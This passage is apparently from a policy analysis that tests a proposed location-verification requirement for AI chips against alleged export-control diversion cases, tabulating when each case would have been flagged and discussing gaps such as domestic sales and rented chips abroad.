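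Industry groups and Nvidia have also worried that foreign customers will distrust American chips and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. The CAIS Action Fund replies that verification would let the United States approve more exports. That argument has become stronger since November 2026, because buyers in Malaysia and Singapore now need a licence, and many would probably prefer a location check to a refusal. Nvidia has decided to impose its own software on foreign cloud companies, which suggests that it considers the commercial risk acceptable.

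Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, and measuring the location more accurately wouldn't change that.

### How the known cases would have turned out

Suppose every AI chip sold since 2023 had supported the location check and had been required to reply from its declared site within 60 days of delivery and weekly after that. Suppose also that BIS had compared the replies with the makers' sales lists. The table gives the likely results. Most of the conduct it covers is still only alleged.

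| Case | Likely result | Earliest flag | What happened instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | No replies from the declared site | By the end of August 2024, for that spring's sales | Vendor audit in October 2024; BIS hold in August 2025 |
| Aperia | No replies from Singapore, or replies from Malaysia | Early 2024, if deliveries began promptly | Anonymous tip by February 2025 |
| ALX Solutions, 2023 invoice | No replies from the customer in Singapore | Early 2024 at the latest | Failed end-use check, date unknown; customs check in December 2024 |
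| Megaspeed | Installed chips reply; the rest are silent | 60 days after each delivery | US investigation opened in 2024 |
| Keelung, 74 servers | No replies from a site without enough power | 60 days after delivery | Customs check, date unknown |
| Operation Gatekeeper, first load | No replies from the declared US user | January 2025, if the check covers domestic sales | Detention of a later load in February 2025 |
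| Janford Realtor, 400 A100s | Unclear, because the chips are an older type | Perhaps never | Charges in November 2025 |
| INF Tech's rented chips | Every chip replies from Indonesia | Never | Newspaper investigation |

In these examples, detection depends mostly on the deadline for a first reply. If chips had to answer only once they were online, Company-1's servers could have gone to China without triggering an alarm. With a deadline, replicas in a warehouse would have been useless because they had no keys to sign a reply.

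Company-1 could still have said that its data centre was late and the servers were in storage. BIS would then have had to grant an extension or send someone to start a few of them. By April 2025, though, the company would have had to explain why a growing number of servers had sent no signal for many months. The missing signals would have been much stronger evidence than a doubtful audit, and would have been available before the alleged diversion of $510 million worth of servers that spring. The alert would have had to go to BIS as well as Super Micro, because Super Micro's own staff allegedly worked to lift its earlier holds.

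For Megaspeed, the check would have settled much of the dispute over 136,000 imported chips. Chips running in Malaysia would have responded, whichever supplier had sold them, and BIS would have had the serial numbers of the rest. The 17,544 GB300s that reportedly arrived in November 2025 should have responded by January 2026. A missing response would not have proved smuggling, since Huang says some of the equipment was still in boxes, but inspectors would have known which chips to ask to see.

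The Gatekeeper result shows a gap in the Chip Security Act. The committee's version covers chips that companies export or transfer abroad. Alan Hao Hsu told Lenovo that his first load was for a user in the United States, so Lenovo would have had no duty to enrol those chips. Janford Realtor and EarthMade also allegedly worked through American companies. Nvidia could narrow the gap by building the feature into every chip and giving domestic buyers a deadline too, but Congress would then be asking American companies to report on equipment they never meant to export.

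Repeated checks would also have tested the allegation that smugglers moved DeepSeek's servers to China after an inspection abroad. If they did, the chips would have responded at first and then all stopped responding at about the same time, which BIS could have noticed within a week or two.

A flagged chip still works, so someone in Shenzhen could keep a smuggled server from contacting the landmarks and train models on it for years. The main penalty is that the seller refuses the buyer's next order, which matters to a company that buys every quarter but hardly affects a shell company that buys once and disappears.

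Most of the alleged diversion so far involved repeat buyers. Super Micro's Company-1, Megaspeed, Aperia and Li Ming's company account for about 95% of the computing capacity on Epoch AI's list of alleged cases, and all of them would probably have had to explain why some of their chips had not responded to location checks. If sellers had cut off these buyers after the first missed deadline, smugglers would have needed many more front companies, each placing one or two orders. They might also have rented more chips abroad, which would have passed every location check.
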